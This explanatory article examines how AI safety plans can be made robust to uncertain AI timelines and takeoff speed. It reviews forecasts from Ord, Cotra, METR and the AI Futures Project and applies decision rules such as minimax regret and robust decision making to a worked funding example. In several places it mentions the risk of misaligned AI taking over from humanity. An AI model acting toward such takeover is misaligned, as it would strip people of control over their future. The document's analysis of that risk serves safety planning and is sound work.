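# Alignment strategies that work without forecasting AI timelines or takeoff speed

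## What are AI timelines and takeoff speed, and how uncertain are they?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Most plans for achieving it, whether research programmes, company promises or laws, include a guess, often unstated, about how soon AI will become powerful enough to transform the world and how fast it will improve after that. Forecasters disagree widely on both, so some researchers and policymakers look for plans that would work acceptably well whatever the answers turn out to be.

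A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. The choice of milestone matters a good deal. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) dates "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord chose this milestone because most plans need to produce results before it. Other forecasters date artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means roughly human-level ability in every domain, or superintelligence, which is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Ord argues that AGI is a sensible milestone to plan around while it is distant, but that people will disagree about when it arrived.

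Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. The classic definition is the time from AGI to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) traces this definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Arrival date and takeoff speed are separate questions. AI could match good human researchers in 2028 but reach superintelligence only in the 2040s, because each further step needs new chip factories and slow experiments. Or it could fall short of human researchers until 2045, then take over AI research and reach superintelligence six months later. A safety plan that relies on studying nearly human-level systems would have more than a decade to do so in the first case and six months in the second.

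Many forecasters nevertheless expect early arrival and fast change to go together. The link is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and people contribute little. If AI already speeds up its own development a good deal, human-level systems arrive sooner, and the same feedback continues past that point. If progress depends mostly on things AI cannot speed up, both the arrival and the takeoff take longer. People's stated forecasts fit this pattern only loosely, partly because they define AGI differently. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version of it in mind, which exaggerates the gap they see between AGI and superintelligence.

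### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

The start and end points of the classic definition are both hard to pin down, so Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in the physical world. The baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes over roughly the last 20 years, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. If AI became able to do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, takeoff speed would be the number of years of progress, at that human rate, made in each calendar year afterward.

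On the fast-takeoff view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software that produces vastly superhuman systems within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but AI then advances it by centuries' worth of human research in months, weeks or even days.

The slow-takeoff view also includes a feedback loop, but the loop closes only once machines have taken over the whole physical supply chain behind AI. That makes the change more gradual, and its effects appear in the physical world before AI has fully automated science. Even in this slower scenario, Cotra still expects the world to become unrecognisable within a matter of years.

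Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff. They think automated science will make research modestly faster, or merely keep it from stagnating. Many of them also expect AGI very soon. So two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. For example, a country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on all the others if that lead gave it weapons centuries ahead of theirs, but not if it only led to a slightly better battery.

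### The case for a broad distribution

People usually argue about whether AI timelines are short or long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord cites both forecasts and thinks most people should not pick a side.

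Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, still disagree, and no single person is in a good position to judge all of their reasons. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must therefore assume that peers outside that range are very unlikely to be right. Ord adds that experts who publish a full distribution rarely give a narrow range. Among the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

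Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines and is the first author of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of planning for the right one.

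Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is broader. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

A single year is therefore a poor summary of such a view. Ord thinks an intelligent policymaker who heard Kokotajlo's whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean between three and five. Some of the public disagreement may come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. For example, "it could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are both true on Ord's distribution.

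Readers misread *AI 2027* in the same way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

Many recent forecasts rely on one measurement, the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates each task, usually in software, by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

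The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with little more than threefold under METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already found the tenfold rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. That slowdown had not happened as of November 2026.

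It is less clear how far this carries over to other work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear speed-up in several measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check. This matters for takeoff because AI cannot fully take over AI research without choosing research directions, which is also hard to check.

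The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular revisions of its forecasts. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The previous medians were only about three months old. The change came partly from new data, which showed that METR's trend was steeper than they had assumed, and partly from a change of judgment. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he cut that to one year.

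In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had not changed much. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

A much larger revision came less than three months later. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive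 before 2028.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. In their own August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive author's settings, and they could not determine why the model had missed it. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The early end of this range therefore depends heavily on one estimate about one company.

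Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a similar warning six days later. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He also put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, allowing for the possibility that developers take precautions that slow them down. He said the risk would be significantly higher if they were certain to proceed at full speed.

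The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) but did not move as far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Erdil and Kokotajlo compared forecasts in late November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. That is roughly double the 28% that Ord had earlier reported for him on nearly the same milestone by the end of the current US presidential term in January 2029.

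The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reported much later median dates, 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events). The milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so a single profession where AI lags could delay it for years. Both groups answered in April and May, before the autumn's news. However, the question assumed that the milestone arrives this century, which makes the medians earlier than if it had allowed for a later date or none at all.

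These dates are more compatible with the AI Futures Project's than they seem. Someone could expect an automated AI researcher in 2027 and still expect the last office profession to be automated only in 2050. But they would also have to expect a slow takeoff, because in a fast one, AI that could improve itself would master the remaining professions within months.

### How past forecasts have done

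Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with outcomes and found that superforecasters and the general public had been the furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

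Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones. In the second half of 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's stricter time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

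The forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

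*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August, the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers had thought it extreme.

This record counts somewhat against Ord's argument. Giving weight to peers who disagree makes sense if their errors are independent, but if most of them expect progress to be slower than it is, including their views makes the whole distribution too late. The correction should probably be modest, because the record covers only eighteen months, all within a single period of acceleration. Todd attributes many of his own early misses to doubting, at the start of 2025, that the previous year's faster trend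 would last. A forecaster who now trusts that trend will do badly if it ends. Most of the misses also concerned benchmarks and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Because the wider economy has changed little so far, forecasts of takeoff, in Cotra's sense, remain largely untested.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) replaced the forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to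 the original forecast. This only partly supports that forecast, because METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime. Cotra had warned in March that the old tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizon, the measurement forecasters rely on most, becomes less precise as models approach the capability levels they most want to know about.

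### Forecasts that move faster than plans

Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. A few years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was 2027. He had moved it later by the time the scenario came out, then moved his forecasts earlier during 2026. They may well move later again. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

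Many useful projects take years to have any effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first outline until enough people have read it, and founding a research field or training a new generation of researchers can take as long. Suppose someone began a five-year project in January 2026 and wanted to finish before the Automated Coder arrived. Lifland's median forecast for its arrival was then early 2032, about a year after the project would end. By April his median had moved to mid-2030, half a year before the project's end. In November, with more than four years of the project left, Lifland and his co-authors expected AI to take over AI research as a whole in 2027.

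## What makes a plan independent of a forecast?

Every plan for making AI safe depends on forecasts to some degree. Even an office that only tests new models would be a poor use of money if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Plans differ in how much value they lose when a forecast is wrong, and in whether they lose more when advanced AI arrives earlier or later than expected. A plan can depend on a forecast because it takes time to put in place, needs a period for work shortly before advanced AI arrives, relies on today's companies, governments or type of AI, or has downsides if the forecast is wrong.

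### Four kinds of dependence

Lead time is how long a piece of work takes before it reduces risk. A project with a long lead time can still be worth starting. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that is begun now and takes five years would probably come out in time. Under the distribution he reproduces for Kokotajlo, it would probably come out too late.

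Other plans need a particular stage of AI development to last long enough. There may be a period when AI can already do useful safety research and people can still correct it. Plans to have AI solve the hard parts of alignment rely on this period, and its length depends much more on takeoff speed than on when advanced AI arrives.

A plan may also depend on the world staying roughly as it is. Ord compares advanced AI arriving in 2028, probably under the same US president and with mostly the same companies and technologies, with it arriving in 2035. By then, today's leading AI companies might have collapsed in a burst bubble, China might be ahead in chips, and the public might want far stricter regulation. AI itself may also work differently. Today's models usually write out their reasoning in words, so people can read it for signs of trouble. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview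 that he considers this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. A plan that relies on it would fail if AI reasoned in some other form.

A plan that needs a long lead time is vulnerable if AI comes early. Working only through existing companies and models saves time, but it makes the plan vulnerable if AI comes late, when today's conditions may no longer hold, so the plan still depends on a forecast.

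Plans also differ in how much harm they do if the forecast is wrong. A book that comes out too late wastes its author's time, but some mistakes do lasting harm. US export controls on AI chips hold China back if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2035, Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired, because China will have had 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. He also worries that people who warned of an early transformation may lose credibility and be ignored later, when the danger is real.

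Plans combine these dependencies differently. Training young alignment researchers has a long lead time, but it doesn't depend on a window or a particular company. If AI comes at an unexpected date, little is lost beyond the money and the trainees' time. A safety-minded company's plan to get ahead of its rivals and then use its lead to work on safety can start at once, but it depends on a window and on that company staying ahead. If takeoff is faster than expected, the company will have helped to bring the danger forward.

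### An example with three scenarios

An invented example shows how the choice between plans can depend on a forecast. A foundation can spend its yearly AI safety budget in three ways. Emergency work, such as better security at today's AI companies, takes effect within months. Foundational research is about how to build reliably aligned systems. Testing capacity is the staff and equipment to measure what new models can do. Each number is the good an option does if a given scenario happens, for example in percentage points of catastrophic risk removed, so it already includes what some writers call leverage.

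| | Soon and fast | Soon and slow | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency work | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Foundational research | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Testing capacity | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The standard method is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, foundational research scores 3.9, while emergency work and testing capacity score 3.7 each. With 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, emergency work scores 4.6, testing capacity 3.6 and foundational research 2.2. Foundational research drops from first to last because the chance of late arrival fell by 20 percentage points. Kokotajlo's forecast for the years before 2029 moved by more than that during 2026.

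If the two early scenarios are equally likely, foundational research is a better choice than emergency work once the chance of late arrival exceeds about 38%. Two people who disagree about that chance would choose differently only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of this threshold, as 30% and 45% do. Estimates of 50% and 90% both favor foundational research.

The philosopher John Broome thinks people should use expected value even when they have little evidence for their probabilities, and make the best guesses they can. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain that many analysts resist this because a policy that is best under someone's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

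### Choosing without probabilities

The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is 1 for emergency work, 0 for foundational research and 3 for testing capacity. A foundation that followed maximin would therefore fund testing capacity.

Maximin has a reputation for being too cautious. The statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, as the economist Charles Manski recalls in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence would change what it recommends. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link climate and the economy, describes maximin's results as often too conservative. The same problem arises with AI if we add a scenario in which superintelligence arrives so quickly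 that all three plans achieve nothing. Every plan's worst result is then zero, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them, even though the choice matters as much as before in the other three scenarios.

Savage proposed minimax regret instead. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best available plan for that scenario. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. A hopeless scenario, where every plan does equally badly, no longer distorts the choice because every plan's regret there is zero.

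In the example, the best payoffs are 6, 5 and 9. A plan's regrets are these payoffs minus its own. The last row is for a foundation that splits its budget evenly between emergency work and foundational research and earns 3, 3 and 5.

| | Soon and fast | Soon and slow | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency work | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Foundational research | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Testing capacity | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
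| Even split | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Testing capacity has the smallest maximum regret of the three single plans, but an even split between emergency work and foundational research has a smaller one still. Emergency work does almost nothing if AI comes late, and foundational research does almost nothing if it comes soon, so the split includes something useful in either case. Because a portfolio can be robust even when none of its parts is, it would be a mistake to judge every project by whether it works in all scenarios.

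Manski (2009) makes the general case for mixing in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*. A planner must divide a population between a familiar treatment, whose value W is known, and a new one, whose value lies somewhere between L and U. If W also lies between L and U, the planner minimises the maximum regret by giving the new treatment to a fraction (U − W)/(U − L) of the population. For example, suppose students complete 2.7 years of high school on average under the existing curriculum, and could complete anywhere from 0 to 4 under a new one. The planner should then give the new curriculum to (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%, of them.

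The fraction grows with what the planner would lose by ignoring the new treatment if it turned out well, and shrinks with what the planner would lose by relying on it if it turned out badly. By the same reasoning, the foundation risks a regret of 8 if it spends everything on emergency work and 6 if it spends everything on foundational research. The best division therefore gives 8/14 of the budget, about 57%, to foundational research and the rest to emergency work, with nothing for testing capacity, even though that is the most robust plan on its own. This lowers the largest regret to about 3.4.

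A robust choice can also be drastic. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret across 100 versions of the models that economists use to set emissions targets, and finds that guarding against errors in those models favours cutting emissions faster.

### The assumption of linear returns

The figures for the split assume that half the money does half the good and that neither kind of work affects the other. If half a research programme is too small to achieve much, so that half the budget yields, say, only a quarter of the full payoff, the split's payoffs fall to 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Its largest regret then rises to 6.5, and testing capacity is the better choice. Returns may also diminish, because the first grants go to the best people. If half the budget yields 70% of the full payoff, the split's payoffs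 are 4.2, 4.2 and 7, and it also has a higher expected value than any undivided plan under either set of probabilities.

Manski finds the same pattern more generally. A planner who maximises expected value will almost always put everything into one option if returns are linear, but a mix may be best if they are nonlinear. Much of the disagreement over whether to bet on one scenario or spread effort across several may therefore be about how quickly returns diminish.

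Linearity is also doubtful because there is only one world. Manski imagines a disease that kills everyone who goes untreated and two drugs, one of which works, though nobody knows which. Giving each drug to half the population saves exactly half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for this or for giving everyone the same drug. But spending half the budget on each kind of AI safety work would not save half of humanity. Manski acknowledges a similar limit in climate policy, since emissions anywhere affect the whole planet. Splitting the AI safety budget makes sense only if the payoffs are reductions in the probability of catastrophe, which roughly add up as long as each is small.

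### Robust decision making

Anyone can compare three plans across three scenarios by hand, but real decisions involve many uncertain quantities. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, developed robust decision making to deal with them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They designed the method for deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or which model connects actions to results.

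Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual practice of predicting first and then acting on the prediction. In their method the analysis runs backward from a proposed plan, in four steps:

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how the plan does.
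3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses, and either settle on a plan or go round again with a better one.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. In 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three of the six uncertain quantities in the analysis caused these overruns, and only in combination: precipitation fell by 10% or more, noticeably less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change hurt imported water supplies more than expected. The agency could then discuss that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

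The method can also expose a forecast that people did not realise they were making. When Congress debated federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies estimated that renewing it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that a future Congress would cover none of the losses of uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share covered from 0 to 100% and found that renewal saved money under most of the assumptions it tried.

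Some of this carries over to AI, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends the method for AI governance. The difficulty is the second step. Hydrologists have a usable model of how rain becomes groundwater. Models of AI progress, such as the AI Futures Project's, estimate dates and speeds, but not how much a given safety plan would reduce risk. Running such a model thousands of times would show in which scenarios a plan runs out of time, but people would still have to judge whether the plan would have worked with enough time.

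### No-regret policies and option value

Climate policy offers another way to act under uncertainty. *No Regrets Options*, part of an assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines a no-regrets option as a way of cutting emissions whose benefits cover its costs even without counting the climate damage avoided. Such an option would be worthwhile even if climate change turned out to be harmless. More generally, a no-regrets policy has benefits that exceed its costs in every plausible scenario. A comparable AI policy might be fixing security flaws in widely used software, which would pay for itself even if AI never became dangerous.

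The term "no-regret policy" uses "regret" differently from Savage. Testing capacity does at least 3 units of good in every scenario, so it is a no-regret policy if it costs the equivalent of 2. But it has some regret in Savage's sense in every scenario, because each scenario has a plan that does better.

The IPCC mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also keep better outcomes possible later. This is close to option value, the extra value a plan has because it lets people change course as they learn more. In 1972, the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues based a definition of robustness on this idea. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, Rosenhead's group scored a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it kept possible.

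Making the water agency's plan flexible reduced the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30. The flexible plan kept the same first steps, but the agency would check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and act if the gap passed a set threshold. The agency chose a version that added more water recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends building such adjustments into a policy from the start. Its example is a "safety valve" for climate policy that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

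Keeping options open differs from waiting. Ord argues that uncertainty about timelines will probably persist until events are already under way, when only crude responses remain. Suppose the foundation saved its money until it knew which scenario was real. If AI came soon, there would be no time left to spend the money, and if AI came late, spending it could at best achieve the full 9. With the first set of probabilities, waiting is therefore worth at most 3.6, less than the 3.9 from committing to foundational research at once.

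It could instead start with emergency work and switch to foundational research if AI had not arrived by, say, 2032. If the late start reduced the payoff of that research from 9 to 7, this plan's payoffs would be 6, 5 and 7. Its expected value would be 6.1 with the first set of probabilities and 5.8 with the second, well above that of any fixed plan. This advantage depends heavily on foundational research losing little by starting late. Much of the advantage disappears if the research needs decades of accumulated work or if the emergency staff cannot do it.

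Plans that adapt also need a signal that comes early enough to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends agreeing in advance on events that would force a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. In a slow takeoff, that event would leave years to respond, but in a fast one it might leave only a few months, which is too little for a government that needs a year to pass a law. The report also warns that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. So a plan that adapts depends less on when these capabilities arrive than a fixed plan does, but it may depend more on takeoff speed.

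### Objections to robustness as a standard

A plan's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone offers the foundation a crash programme that would do 12 units of good in the soon-and-fast scenario and none in the others. Its largest regret is 9, so the foundation turns it down. But adding it to the list raises the best possible payoff in the soon-and-fast scenario from 6 to 12, which raises the largest regret of testing capacity from 5 to 9. Emergency work, with a largest regret of 8, is now the best single plan, so an option the foundation rejects has changed its choice between two others. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection to Savage's rule in 1954.

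The problem gets worse when a plan unfolds over years. Halpern and Leung (2015) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that it is unclear whether the list should include opportunities that have already passed. Someone planning in 2030 could measure regret against what is still possible, or against a world in which people had founded the right research field in 2020, and the choice might change their decision.

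Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replacing regret with a fixed standard of what is good enough. If the foundation requires at least 3 units of good in every scenario, testing capacity and the even split both pass, and the crash programme doesn't affect either result. They consider this approach especially suitable for catastrophic risks, because a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

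A fixed standard also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose it, and none of these plans would pass if it were 4 units instead of 3. Like maximin, it fails in the hopeless scenario, because no plan can meet the standard there.

A deeper objection is that choosing the scenarios already involves a forecast. If the foundation leaves out soon-and-fast arrival as too far-fetched, foundational research has the smallest maximum regret of the single plans. If it leaves out late arrival, emergency work has no regret. Maximin and minimax regret give every listed scenario full weight, however improbable, so the result depends almost entirely on how improbable a scenario must be before the planner excludes it.

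Counting the scenarios in which a plan does well still weights them implicitly. Two of the three scenarios in the example are early ones, so a simple count gives early arrival twice the weight of late arrival. Dividing late arrival into the 2040s, the 2050s and after 2060 would give it more weight than early arrival. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead's measure is equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and giving each a value of one or zero, and they suspect that probabilities enter robustness "via the back door".

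They do offer a partial defence, which is that an analyst can test a plan against many probability distributions instead of many scenarios. If the evidence does not single out one distribution as correct, counting how many favour the plan need not amount to assigning them probabilities. But they concede that this does not help when the analyst counts scenarios, since exactly one scenario will come true.

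The objection shows that robust methods still need some forecasting, though usually a rougher kind. The foundation has to decide whether late arrival is plausible at all, which is easier than deciding whether its probability is 30% or 45%. The method won't help people who disagree about whether late arrival is plausible.

Finally, there is opportunity cost, the value of what the same resources would otherwise have achieved. The IPCC explains that no-regrets options can exist only where an economy is wasting something, for example because people lack information or prices are distorted. In an economy that already uses everything efficiently, any cut in emissions means giving up something else. Engineering studies of particular industries usually assumed some waste and therefore found cheap or even profitable cuts, while economy-wide models assumed efficiency and so always showed a cost.

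The same dispute arises for AI safety, where experienced people are scarce. A government that hires twenty specialists to test models may take them away from research that would have mattered more if AI came late. Most policies that look free of regret look that way only because nobody has counted the work their staff would otherwise have done.

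## Should effort go mainly to the case where AI arrives soon?

Few people have the skills to work on AI safety, and no one can prepare for every way AI might develop. Many in the field prepare mainly for early arrival, including some who think AI is more likely to arrive late. They usually justify this by multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage, meaning the good a given effort would do if that scenario happened. By this rule, a scenario with a 20% chance deserves more attention than one with an 80% chance if the same effort would do more than four times as much good in the less likely scenario.

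Trevor Levin applies the rule to a career choice in a post on the blog Multiplier. Someone can start work in AI policy in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036, when its effect runs out. People will make the most important decisions about AI over many years, both before and after powerful AI arrives, so Levin doesn't treat its arrival as a deadline for this person's career. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, puts roughly 15% of the importance of those decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On those figures, taking the degree is slightly better, scoring 63 up to the end of 2036 (1.4 × (25 + 20)), compared with 60 for starting work at once (15 + 25 + 20).

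Levin then assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 has a third of it. The shares of the four periods become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and starting at once wins by 87 to 61. Levin adapted the multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. They don't need to be accurate for this choice, because starting at once wins if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. The degree would have to double the person's usefulness to make up for a threefold difference.

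### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ord's *Broad Timelines* urges planners to take a wide range of dates seriously. In a reply, Greenblatt accepts the wide range but thinks that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years, which Levin translates into September 2028, and 50% within five years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and warns that such guesses are unstable. These figures are well below the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, so the argument doesn't depend on expecting AI next year.

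One of Greenblatt's reasons is that the problem will have received less attention if AI arrives soon. Governments and other newcomers will have had little time to start on it, so each person already working on it will have contributed a larger share of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt (2015) had already argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early work is worth more, because extra work brings diminishing returns and more people will join later. The field might be preparing too little for early arrival, even if it is relatively unlikely, because nobody can prepare for it later.

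Early arrival is also easier to plan for. People know which companies would probably build the AI, roughly which techniques they would use and which politicians would be in office. Greenblatt adds that people think more practically about events that are close and concrete.

He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks that most work does more good where the danger is greater. The researcher Oscar Delaney has pointed out that how far this favours early arrival depends on a person's overall view of the risk. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance and brings a 30% risk of catastrophe, while late arrival has a 75% chance and brings a 4% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 7.5 of the 10.5 percentage points of total risk, so it is the natural case to work on. But someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI comes soon, say 95% likely, may see a realistic chance of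 success only if it comes late. The higher risk leaves more room for reduction but may be much harder to reduce.

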